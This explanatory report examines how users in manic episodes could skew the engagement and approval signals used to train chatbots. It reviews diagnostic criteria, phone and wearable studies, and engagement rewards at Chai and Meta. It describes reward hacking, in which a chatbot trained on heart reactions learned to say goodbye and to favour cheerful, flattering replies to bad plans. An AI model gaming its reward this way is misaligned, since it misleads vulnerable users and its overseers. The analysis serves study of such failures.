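# Chatbots trained on engagement or approval, and users whose illness makes them keep talking

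## Mania, chatbots and the signals used to train them

Mania is a period of at least a week of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and raised energy, severe enough to impair a person's life. People in this state typically talk more than usual and need less sleep. It occurs in bipolar disorder, in which episodes of mania, or of a milder form called hypomania, usually alternate with depression. Psychiatrists call the stable mood between episodes euthymia. Chatbots can be trained on records of how much people use them and how well they like the replies. Mania changes how much a person talks and how pleased that person feels, so it can change those records and, through them, how the chatbot later behaves.

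In an invented case, a woman in the second week of a manic episode sleeps three hours a night and wakes feeling rested. Between midnight and five in the morning, she sends a chatbot several hundred messages about a company she plans to found. She thanks it often, gives many of its replies a thumbs-up, and reopens the app minutes after closing it. The operator's log records message counts, session lengths, return visits and ratings, and her results are among the day's best on all four. It doesn't record that she has just moved her savings or how frightened her husband is.

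### The diagnostic criteria

Clinicians commonly diagnose mania by the criteria in DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* (Muhammad, 2026) notes that the manual's later text revision kept the core criteria and minimum durations.

DSM-5 asks first for a change in both mood and energy. The person's mood must be abnormally and persistently elevated, expansive or irritable, and activity or energy must be abnormally high too. Both changes must last at least a week, for most of the day on nearly every day, though any duration will do if the person needs hospital care. The person must also show at least three of the following seven symptoms (four if the mood is only irritable), to a degree that clearly departs from his or her usual behaviour:

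- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep, for example feeling rested after three hours
- more talk than usual, or a pressure to keep talking
- racing thoughts, or a flight from one idea to the next
- distractibility
- more goal-directed activity, whether social, sexual, at work or at school, or else physical agitation
- heavy involvement in things likely to end badly, such as spending sprees or foolish investments

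Finally, the episode must markedly impair the person's work or social life, require a hospital stay to prevent harm, or include psychotic features such as delusions. Episodes caused by a drug or another medical condition do not count. Under DSM-5, however, a full manic episode that starts during antidepressant treatment counts if it outlasts the treatment's physiological effect.

Hypomania has the same seven symptoms as mania and requires the same number of them, but they need to last only four consecutive days. The change must be out of character and noticeable to others, but not severe enough to cause marked impairment or put the person in hospital. An episode with any psychotic feature counts as manic. A single manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, while bipolar II disorder requires at least one hypomanic and one depressive episode and no history of mania. Hypomania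 probably matters more for chatbots than its mildness suggests, because someone who still goes to work, pays for a subscription and writes coherent messages will leave a chat log with very few signs of illness.

### Which symptoms raise chatbot use

Three of the seven symptoms are directly relevant to how much a person uses a chatbot. The most obvious is talkativeness. *Digital Phenotyping in Bipolar Disorder* (Orsolini, Fiorani and Volpe, 2020) says patients may become "hyper-verbal" in a manic episode. Friends and relatives limit this kind of talk when they get tired, change the subject or go to bed, but a chatbot answers every message at any hour, for as long as the subscription allows.

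The reduced need for sleep in mania leaves more time to talk to a chatbot. A person who goes from eight hours of sleep a night to three gains thirty-five waking hours a week, at times when almost nobody else is awake to talk to. Mania also increases goal-directed activity, which gives the person more to use a chatbot for. Someone who has started a business, a book and a lawsuit in the same fortnight has a real use for a program that drafts plans and letters, so many of the extra conversations will look like work.

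The remaining symptoms have less certain effects. Grandiosity could make a person prefer replies that agree with a grand plan, which would affect ratings more than message counts. Distractibility could instead make a person end conversations early.

An older description of mania fits the problem even better than the modern checklist. According to *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept*, textbook authors from Emil Kraepelin onward described mania by elevated mood, pressured speech and hyperactivity, and gave none of them priority. A clinician could diagnose mania in a patient whose mood was not elevated. The Research Diagnostic Criteria and DSM-III, the manual's third edition, were the first to give mood priority. In the older description, pressured speech and hyperactivity are amounts of behaviour, which can be counted in a usage log, and elevated mood is a feeling that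 users can express with a thumbs-up.

Not every manic person is elated, however. Under DSM-5, the main mood can be irritability instead, and mania can also occur "with mixed features", meaning that at least three depressive symptoms, such as low mood, worthlessness or thoughts of death, accompany a full manic episode. A person in such a state might write as many messages as the woman in the example but like hardly any of the answers. Compulsive reassurance-seeking, which is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder, can also produce long conversations that the person doesn't enjoy, because each answer brings only brief relief before they ask the same anxious question again. An illness can therefore make people talk more to a chatbot without making them like its answers more.

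### How many people, and how many of them know

WHO's *Bipolar disorder* (2025) estimates that 37 million people, or 0.5% of the world's population, had the condition in 2021, about 34 million of them adults. A *Lancet* review, also titled *Bipolar disorder* (2025), gives roughly 40 million. Other publications give figures at least twice as high, mostly because they count over a longer period. NeuRA's *Worldwide prevalence* (2021) reports that around 0.5% of people have the disorder in a given year and around 1% have it at some point in their lives. Orsolini and colleagues give a lifetime prevalence of 1% to 2.4%.

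If bipolar disorder were as common among a chatbot's 100 million users as it is worldwide, 500,000 of them would have it. Far fewer would be manic in any one week, since depression is the predominant phase of the illness. The true share could be higher or lower among chatbot users, and it may well differ between a coding assistant and a companion app. But even a small fraction of 500,000 is a large number of people, and the symptoms above would make each of them account for more of the log than an ordinary user.

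A company could not find these users just by asking about diagnoses. According to WHO, many people with bipolar disorder are misdiagnosed or untreated. Someone having a first manic episode may have had no reason to expect it.

People who know their diagnosis may still not recognise a manic episode. In psychiatry, insight means a patient's awareness of being ill and sound judgement about what the unusual experiences mean. *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* links low insight in acute mania to severe symptoms affecting movement, energy, sexual interest, sleep and the rate of speech. These overlap heavily with the symptoms that raise chatbot use, so the heaviest users in an episode may also be the least able to say that something is wrong. This association does not establish why patients lose insight. Executive function, the mental skills behind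 planning and self-control, may play some part in insight among patients recovering from mania, but it does not seem to predict insight independently.

Part of the explanation is probably how the symptoms feel to the person who has them. People notice most illnesses through pain, weakness or fatigue, but a manic person may feel rested, quick and unusually able, and so has little reason to suspect illness. Mania also affects the judgement needed to notice the change. Inflated self-esteem makes other people's worry easy to dismiss, and a relative who urges rest may seem slow or jealous.

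*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a review by Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), links mania to shorter sleep and more communication. It names poor insight as one of the things that have held back self-monitoring by patients. A thumbs-up button is also a form of self-report, and a user who presses it to rate a reply may be in a state where nearly everything seems good.

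### How developers train a chatbot

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. In the next stage, fine-tuning on examples, developers continue the training on a much smaller collection of conversations with good replies, and the model learns the form of a helpful answer.

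Examples only go so far, because writing excellent replies is slow and because judging a reply is often easier than composing one. In the last stage developers therefore optimise the chatbot against a score. They first gather judgements, typically by showing someone two replies to the same prompt and recording which one that person prefers. From these they train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)*. In the most common version, they fit the scores so that

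P(reply 1 beats reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two replies with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A two-point lead gives the higher-scoring one about an 88% chance.

The chatbot then produces replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. Developers normally maximise the average reward minus a penalty proportional to how far the chatbot has drifted from the fine-tuned model. The penalty slows the chatbot's drift into odd text that happens to score highly, but it does not correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

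This procedure does not depend on where the judgements came from. A reward model can predict whether a user will send another message or press a heart, just as it can predict a paid rater's preference. Some companies have used user signals of this kind. In each case, the same optimisation step pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model's score represents.

### Engagement, approval and paid ratings

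An engagement signal measures how much people use a chatbot, such as whether they reply again, how many messages they send, and whether they come back the next day. It is attractive to companies because every user produces it all the time, for free, without being asked for an opinion. But the signal is ambiguous. People keep writing because an answer helped them, because it was wrong and they are trying to fix it, or because they cannot stop.

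An approval signal, such as a thumbs-up, shows that a user liked a reply. It is closer to an opinion about quality than engagement is, since a person who sends forty messages in exasperation will not usually approve of the replies. But most people never press the button. Those who do are a self-selected group, in which talkative people in high spirits could easily be over-represented.

Companies also hire annotators from outside the conversation to compare or grade replies, usually under written instructions. These annotators have no stake in the user's business plan and are presumably rested, so their ratings are protected from the user's mood. The ratings can still reflect the annotators' own tastes, which can include a liking for warm and flattering answers, and they are limited by how little the annotators see. A single exchange about a pitch to investors may read the same whether the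 user is well or manic. The evidence of illness often lies in the timing and number of the messages, or in how the person was a month earlier, and an annotator grading one reply may have none of that information.

In the invented case, mania directly raises engagement by keeping the user awake and writing for longer, and it raises approval by elevating the user's mood. It has little effect on the annotator's rating, but the annotator could easily approve the same encouraging reply for other reasons.

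### When a measure of satisfaction becomes a measure of illness

Suppose the same woman sent the same chatbot twenty messages a day a month ago, when she was neither manic nor depressed, and now sends four hundred. If the chatbot has not changed, the additional 380 carry no information about the quality of its replies. They are illness-driven use, meaning use that rises because of the user's condition and not because the replies are better. Her use depends on at least the quality of the replies and her own state. Use works tolerably well as a sign of quality while the user's state holds steady, as it roughly does for most users in most weeks. The central question is under what conditions use becomes a measure of illness instead of satisfaction.

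A high engagement count during a manic episode does not by itself mean that training will go wrong. If mania raised the score of every reply by the same amount, the differences between replies would not change, and a reward model fitted to those differences would be unaffected by the user's episode. Training goes wrong only if her state changes which replies score higher, or if some replies score higher because they help keep her in that state. Whether either happens depends on the signal, how the developers turn it into a reward, and how the replies affect her.

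This can happen without anyone intending it. A product manager may reasonably choose return visits as a target because people mostly return to things they find useful. The engineer who fits the reward model works from text and numbers that don't record users' sleep or diagnoses, and the training algorithm raises whatever score it is given. A company appalled by the idea of exploiting sick customers could still produce a chatbot that suits them badly, and might be slow to notice because the figures its staff watch would be rising.

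## What phones and wearables record when a person becomes manic

A manic episode will show up in a usage log only if it changes how much a person communicates, or at what hours, by more than ordinary variation. Psychiatric researchers have looked for such changes through digital phenotyping, which means inferring a person's state from data that phones and wearables collect in daily life. Typically an app logs calls, texts and movement in the background, a clinician rates the patient's symptoms every few weeks, and the researchers look for parts of the log that rise and fall with the ratings. For mania, most researchers use the Young Mania Rating Scale, which covers symptoms such as elevated mood and physical restlessness. A total score below 5 means full remission.

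Kutcher and colleagues searched five databases in February 2026 and found 57 studies of this kind in adults with bipolar disorder. They sorted the measures into eight categories: physical activity, heart rate, skin conductance, location, light exposure, sleep, speech and smartphone use. Mania broadly went with more movement, more communication, and shorter and earlier sleep.

Some of this agreement follows from the definition of mania. Clinicians recognise it partly by increased talking and reduced sleep, so patients with high mania scores should usually show at least one of these. It is more useful to know how large the change is outside the clinic, and whether a measure as crude as a count of calls or messages can detect it.

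### Calls and text messages

The clearest positive result comes from a Danish study, *Smartphone data as an electronic biomarker of illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2015), which followed 61 patients for six months and rated their symptoms monthly. When mania scores were higher, patients made and received more calls, spent longer on the phone each day and sent more texts.

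The group then studied 29 patients with moderate to severe symptoms for twelve weeks, with ratings every two weeks. *Behavioral activities collected through smartphones and the association with illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2016) again found more outgoing texts with more severe mania. As mania became more severe, calls overall grew longer but outgoing calls grew shorter, and the texts that patients received contained fewer characters. Their friends may have been tiring of the exchange, though a burst of short texts may simply draw short answers.

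*Using Smartphones to Monitor Bipolar Disorder Symptoms* (Beiwinkel, Kindermann and colleagues, 2016), a German pilot study, offers weaker support. The researchers lent 13 outpatients phones with unlimited calls and texts for up to a year. Patients who made more calls had higher mania scores. One standard deviation more calls went with about half a standard deviation more on the mania scale (standardised coefficient 0.48; P = .03, meaning chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 3% of the time). But that model also included mood and movement. With the communication measures alone, the coefficient fell to 0.19 and was not significant.

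Kutcher and colleagues say the German study linked more outgoing texts to more manic symptoms, but its own figures show no such link (P = .65). The study did find a link with calls, but it came from comparing different patients, and a patient who phones a lot may just be sociable. For a usage log, the relevant comparison is between the same person well and ill, and Beiwinkel and colleagues found no significant change in calls or texts there. However, their patients had few manic symptoms, with an average score of 2.7, well inside the range for remission.

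*Behavioral and Self-reported Data Collected From Smartphones* (Dominiak, Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 51 patients in Warsaw, who took part for an average of 208 days. On manic days, patients placed a larger share of their calls themselves than on euthymic days (β = 2.73, P = .03). By that coefficient, a rise in the share from 70% to 80% multiplies the odds that a day is manic by about 1.3. Patients did not make significantly more calls or send significantly more texts when manic. The share of outgoing calls was the only one of thirteen measures that separated mania from euthymia. Thirteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about half the time, so this result needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

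The researchers' evidence on texts is stronger for the severity of mania. Each additional text a day was associated with 0.116 more points on the mania scale (P < .001), or roughly one point for every nine texts. When the researchers pooled manic days with mixed days, on which patients also had depressive symptoms, they also found that patients sent more texts. Most of that difference seems to come from the mixed days, which counts slightly against any explanation that people write more because they feel wonderful.

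The most thorough monitoring comes from BipoSense, a study in Dresden that combined continuous phone logging with daily diaries and a clinical interview every two weeks for a year. In *Digital phenotyping* (2020), Ebner-Priemer, Mühlbauer and colleagues used its data on 29 patients. They combined several measures, mostly of phone calls, into a single score for communicativeness, built similar scores for sleep and activity, and compared each patient's days with that patient's own average. Patients were more manic on days when they were more active (β = 0.123) and on days when they slept less and woke earlier (β = −0.098). Communicativeness did not help predict mania (β = −0.012, 95% interval −0.053 to 0.029). Together, the three scores explained only 3.2% of the daily variation in mania.

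*Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 patients from the same study, who had 20 manic or hypomanic episodes between them. It uses a method from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a measurement drifts outside its normal range, with the range set separately for each patient. The phone data did not detect episodes reliably. Kutcher and colleagues report that no measure of social phone use significantly distinguished manic episodes from euthymia (stable mood).

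The patients' own daily mood ratings did better than the sensors. People in mania often lack insight, but they can still report an excellent mood without thinking that anything is wrong. The self-ratings were also weak, with a loading of only 0.19 on the underlying measure of mania in the analysis by Ebner-Priemer and colleagues, compared with about 0.9 for the clinicians' rating scales.

### Why the counts disagree

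The simplest explanation is that some of these studies recorded very little mania. BipoSense recorded 9,509 euthymic days, 291 hypomanic days and 56 manic days, the last from three manic episodes. The twelve-week Danish study recruited people who were already moderately or severely ill. If communication rises mainly in full mania, both results could be right. Hypomania would then also cause less extra chatbot use than its symptoms suggest.

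The studies also logged forms of communication that many people were abandoning. Beiwinkel and colleagues could not record WhatsApp or Facebook. In the Warsaw data, patients sent no texts on most days and a great many on a few (median 0 per day, mean 3.8, standard deviation 13.3), so an average describes the data poorly. A patient who sent two hundred messages through another app would appear to have sent none.

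Even a complete count of calls does not show how talkative a person is, because one call may last ten seconds and another two hours. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, argue that words spoken per minute would be closer to the diagnostic criterion than the number of incoming calls. They looked for a better measure in location data from BipoSense, including the number of different places a patient visited. No single measure met their targets for both catching episodes and avoiding false alarms, so choosing a measure more carefully does not guarantee a better detector.

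Phone use also varied among patients in manic or mixed states in Warsaw, from very long calls to hardly any use. One possible reason is that different symptoms of mania affect phone use in opposite ways. In *A Smartphone App to Monitor Mood Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, patients rated their own symptoms twice a day. More texts were associated with better mood, but fewer outgoing texts were associated with more rapid thoughts. Both associations were small, with coefficients of 0.04 and −0.02.

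*Objective smartphone data as a potential diagnostic marker* compared bipolar patients with healthy people and found that the patients had more texts and longer calls in every mood state, including euthymia. Heavy communication may therefore be normal for a person. Only a change from their usual level could indicate an episode, and a company would need weeks of earlier data on the same user to detect it.

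Together, these results make it likely that severe mania increases outgoing communication in at least some patients. They do not show that the increase is large or consistent, and they provide only weak evidence of any increase in hypomania.

### Typing and voice

BiAffect, an app from the University of Illinois Chicago, records details of phone typing that a message count leaves out: the delay between keys, the use of backspace and autocorrect, and the phone's movement. Chatbot users mostly type, so these measures seem applicable to chatbots too.

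The findings on typing are limited and partly contradictory. According to Kutcher and colleagues, Liu and colleagues divided people with mood disorders into three groups by how often they used backspace, and found higher mania ratings in the group that used it most. Zulueta and colleagues, in a small sample, found that backspace use fell as mania symptoms rose. Either result is plausible, since a manic person might make more mistakes or might stop bothering to correct them. Stange and colleagues found that unstable typing speed predicted later depression but not later mania. In Zulueta's data, depression was associated with more typing sessions, the opposite of what one would expect if people simply typed more when they had more energy.

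Voice has produced much better results. Researchers extract acoustic features such as pitch, loudness and the length of pauses, and train a classifier to tell manic recordings from others. They usually report its performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen manic recording higher than a randomly chosen non-manic one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1. Another team led by Faurholt-Jepsen obtained an AUROC of 0.89 for mania and 0.78 for depression from the everyday phone calls of 28 outpatients.

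The table gives results for mania or hypomania that Kutcher and colleagues collected, including some from wearables.

| Data | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Voice in everyday phone calls | 28 outpatients | 0.89 |
| Spoken journal entries | 93 inpatients | 0.90 |
| Voice in weekly calls with clinicians | 6 outpatients | 0.81 |
| Voice in conversations with clinicians | 21 inpatients | 0.89 within patients, 0.73 across patients |
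| Sleep and body-clock timing from a wristband | 111 patients | 0.98 for mania, 0.95 for hypomania |
| Sleep, activity and heart rate from a wristband | 54 patients | 0.85 |
| Sleep, activity and heart rate from a wearable | 24 patients | 0.88 |

Among the 21 inpatients, a model that compared a patient's speech with earlier recordings of the same patient did considerably better than the best model that worked across patients. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues found that the acoustic signs of mania also differed between men and women.

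Most of this information is lost when a person types. Text doesn't record pitch or loudness, and the operator of a text chatbot sees when a message arrived but not necessarily how the user typed it. The voice results are more directly relevant to spoken conversations with a chatbot, which would preserve the acoustic signal.

### Sleep and activity at night

Sleep gives the most consistent evidence, and it is relevant to when people use a chatbot. The highest figures in the table come from Lim and colleagues, whose model used 36 features of sleep and its timing, drawn from the wristband data of 111 patients, to predict whether a patient would be in an episode the next day. The best predictor was a shift in circadian phase, the position of the body's daily clock relative to day and night. Earlier shifts went with mania and later shifts with depression.

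This fits the BipoSense finding that manic days followed shorter nights and earlier waking. If patients lose much of their sleep by waking early, any additional chatbot use may cluster around four or five in the morning more than around one.

Movement at night can also help predict mania. Lee and colleagues followed 135 patients with bipolar disorder and tried to predict episodes within the next three days. The number of steps a patient took in the eight hours before sunrise was an important predictor of mania and hypomania. It also helped predict depression, so it indicates a disturbed night but not which kind of episode is coming. In a Japanese cohort, bedroom light at night was also associated with manic symptoms, but light may help cause episodes as well as reveal them.

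Ortiz and colleagues found that the earliest sign of hypomania was greater variability within a night's sleep, which appeared a median of three days before the episode. Greater variability in activity within the day appeared a median of two and a half days before. If this holds, a person's hours of chatbot use could become irregular while their messages still read normally and before a clinician would diagnose an episode.

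### What the accuracies leave out

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.89 can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare mania is. BipoSense patients were manic or hypomanic on about 3% of days. A classifier with that AUROC could catch about 80% of manic days while wrongly flagging about 20% of the others. In 1,000 days with 33 manic ones, it would correctly flag 26 and raise 193 false alarms. Wu and colleagues' study of 24 patients had the same problem. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.88 for manic episodes but an F1 score of only 0.25, where 1 would mean it caught every episode and raised no false alarms. Mania would be rarer still among all the users of a chatbot, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

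There is also reason to doubt that the figures would hold at another clinic. Kutcher and colleagues assessed 23 studies that built predictive models, and none had tested its model on an outside dataset. Of the 57 studies they reviewed in total, 34 had 50 or fewer participants, and the smallest had six. Some models also used many features for few people, such as the one by Cho and colleagues, which used 130 features for 37 patients. Each patient supplied many days of data, but a model can still mistake the habits of 37 individuals for signs of illness. Such problems are common outside bipolar research too. Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, found a median of 52 participants and a median length of eight weeks across 65 smartphone studies of many health conditions.

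Short studies often end before a patient has an episode. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues used the clinical history of one published sample to estimate that each patient had less than a 40% chance of an episode of any kind in six months.

Clinical ratings are sparse even when an episode occurs. A monthly interview about the previous four days covers 24 days in half a year and leaves 158 unknown. Researchers fill the gaps by assumption. Dominiak and colleagues, for example, applied each assessment to the seven days before it and the two days after. This gave them 982 patient-days of data, but those days rest on only 196 separate assessments of mood.

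This matters most for claims of early warning. Guth and colleagues point out that dating the start of an episode wrong by three days can make a late confirmation look like a prediction. Ortiz and colleagues report that sleep changes just three days before hypomania, which they measured with a questionnaire that patients filled in themselves, so the warning may be real but its length is uncertain.

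Missing data could bias the results in the other direction. People may leave a wearable uncharged or use a phone erratically because they are ill, and few studies modelled such gaps. Members of the review team had earlier found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder recharged their devices and answered questionnaires more readily when their symptoms were mild. Studies that depend on patients' cooperation may therefore lose data when symptoms are worst. If illness makes people write more, a chatbot's log would have the opposite bias, with the most data coming from the worst weeks.

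### From phone calls to chatbots

None of the eight categories in the review by Kutcher and colleagues covers conversations with a chatbot, so the phone studies are indirect evidence about chatbot use. Mania's effect on chatbot use could plausibly be larger or smaller than its effect on phone use.

Mania may affect chatbot use more than phone use, because a phone call needs two people. A manic person's call count depends on who picks up, how long they will listen and whether they ring back. Several of the findings seem to reflect that limit. Patients in Warsaw placed a larger share of their calls themselves, and the texts that Danish patients received became shorter. In another analysis of BipoSense, the only call measures that distinguished the one or two weeks before a manic episode from euthymia were missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls. If other people's patience limits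 how much a manic person can talk, the wish to talk would produce only a weak signal in a phone log. A chatbot removes that limit, so the number of exchanges would follow the user's own drive much more closely.

In Warsaw, patients with more severe manic symptoms also missed more incoming calls, while sending more texts. Dominiak and colleagues suggest that distraction made them miss the calls. Whatever the reason, they were sending more and paying less attention to what came in. That works badly with a friend who wants to be heard, but a person can keep messaging a chatbot without paying attention to its replies.

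A chatbot log also measures talkativeness much more closely than a count of calls does, because it contains every word the user wrote and the minute each message arrived. It could show an increase that the phone studies did not detect.

However, manic people direct their sociability at other people. They may want company, an audience or sex, and a chatbot is a poor source of all three. The evidence on physical activity is firmer than the evidence on communication, and a person who is out walking or rearranging the house at night is not necessarily typing. In Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues' twelve-week study, the phone's screen stayed on longer as depression became more severe, with no matching result for mania, so long hours on a device could just as easily come from a depressed person who cannot sleep.

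The size of the effect is even harder to apply to chatbots. The invented woman in the previous section went from twenty messages a day to four hundred. Nothing in the phone data suggests that a twentyfold rise is typical, so she should count as an extreme case. But extreme cases may matter more than typical ones here. If chatbot messages are spread as unevenly as the texts in the Warsaw data, most manic users might write about as much as usual while a few write an enormous amount, and most of the logged messages from manic users would come from those few. A study with three manic episodes could easily include none of these heavy writers.

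The evidence is stronger for a change in the hours of use than for an increase in the amount of use. The sleep findings come from some of the larger samples and agree with the BipoSense analysis, which compared days within the same patient, whereas the findings on the number of calls and texts conflict. Being awake at night gives manic people an opportunity to use a chatbot, but these findings don't show whether they do. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same users' messages when they are well and when they are ill, with clinical ratings frequent enough to tell the two apart.

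## How usage and approval become training rewards

A manic user's extra messages can change a chatbot only if its operator uses message counts, return visits or ratings to build or choose the next version. Some companies have described in detail how they use predictions of users' reactions, either directly as a training reward or to pick the replies that the chatbot will learn from. They also test new versions on some users and release the ones that people like or use more. These release decisions can push a chatbot towards heavier use even if no usage data went into its training.

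### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will keep talking. Their data was 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. In the simplest version, they labelled a reply 1 if the user answered it and 0 if the conversation stopped there. Labelling the last two replies of a conversation 0 worked better, perhaps because conversations often start to fail before they end.

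Chai's chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method is called best-of-N sampling, and it did not involve retraining the chatbot on the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four drafts will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of sixteen about 1.8. Going from four drafts to sixteen made conversations about 14% longer. Selection alone can therefore considerably change what users read.

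The researchers measured these effects with A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. With a reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot alone. A separate thirty-day test compared three reward models. One that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of users still active on day thirty, by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A model that predicted both raised retention the most, by 30.3%.

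The replies that keep someone typing in one session are not always the ones that bring them back a month later, so a company that wants engagement has to decide which kind it wants. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer and return more often when they find the replies captivating. This assumption doesn't account for the user's own state.

### Hearts as a direct reward

Meta has trained a chatbot to win more approval, using the heart reactions that people leave on replies from its assistant, Meta AI (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). To leave one, a user has to press and hold a reply and then choose the heart. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one.

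Meta chose hearts, an approval signal, partly because they predicted whether people would come back. A new user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of first-day replies that received a heart was ten percentage points higher. For thumbs-up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds.

The researchers built a set of a million examples from these reactions. They over-sampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the set, which would otherwise have contained almost none. Each example held the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. The researchers then trained a classifier, built on a small version of Meta's language model Llama, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, which they call P[Love]. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on later conversations.

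The researchers then trained a much larger Llama model against three rewards at once. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from annotators' comparisons of replies and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward, P[Love], had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each prompt, the model produced four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Each finished version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

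| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% interval for the smaller rise is about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so the true effect could be close to zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as an independent trial even though one person may send hundreds of prompts and give hearts generously throughout.

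Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but their own figures show that both fell. The drop in helpfulness is modest for any single reply. A reply that scores 0.25 lower would still win about 44% of the time under the formula given earlier for comparing two replies. The safety loss has a clearer cause. Users rarely put a heart on refusals, even correct ones, so P[Love] gave some correct refusals lower scores. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the training data, which helped only a little, and they relied on the safety reward to make up the difference.

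The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, because people often give a heart as they sign off. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot wished them a fantastic day and said bye, and did the same after the next line of gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting something that merely accompanies good replies. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

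This failure suggests that not every user signal teaches a chatbot to keep people talking, since a reward for approval made this one more inclined to end the conversation. The reward also made its tone warmer and more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed the length of its replies. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers considered P[Love] useful mainly for tone and style. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so an encouraging reply to a bad plan could score very well.

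The same reward model can also be used to screen versions that weren't trained on hearts before they are released. Han and colleagues tested this on ten earlier versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between each version's average P[Love] score on 10,000 prompts and the change in hearts when Meta tested it on users. They propose using the score to block any version likely to receive fewer hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

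### Predicted replies as a filter

Meta's other detailed account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers a product closer to Chai's, in which people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes fifteen versions of the underlying model, seven of them from before the public launch in July 2024. The team's stated goal is to increase how many people use the characters and how much they use them.

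The main reward, however, came from a model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, not from users' behaviour. Meta asked the annotators which reply was more engaging, so this reward still favours engagement. In a small study, this model and models trained on users' behaviour also mostly favoured the same versions.

Behaviour came in through several classifiers that predict what a user will do after a reply. The most important is p(continue), the probability that the user sends another message within ten minutes. Others predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. Only p(continue) and the thumbs-up model proved reliable enough to keep, and the team used them to help choose training examples, in a procedure called rejection sampling:

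1. Take a prompt *x* from recent conversations with users.
2. Generate *k* candidate replies, y₁ to yₖ.
3. Score each one and find the highest-scoring reply, y\*.
4. Keep y\* as a training example if its score r(x, y\*) is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise discard the prompt.

The team then fine-tunes the next version on the surviving examples. The chatbot learns to imitate replies that did well, without receiving a score at this stage. A reply that would probably stop the conversation is less likely to be among those examples.

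Nie and colleagues found these user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning for four reasons. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good-nights, much as Han and colleagues found with hearts. The share of positive labels differs so much between, say, romantic role-play and image requests that a classifier can predict the labels well from the type of conversation alone. Finally, the classifiers gave too much weight to the user's mood or satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

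That last bias matters most for users with mania, whose elevated mood may show in everything they write. Filtering reduces the problem because it compares candidate replies to the same prompt, which all share the same cheerful history. But that history could still raise the best-scoring reply above a fixed threshold. If the score includes predictions of user behaviour, cheerful conversations would be overrepresented in the training examples.

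A company also has to choose which conversations to draw prompts from. Meta removed near-duplicates, allowed no character to supply more than 3% of conversations, and required at least 10% to be first exchanges. It also balanced short conversations against long ones, partly to keep its heaviest users. Nie and colleagues list no similar limit on how many conversations can come from one person.

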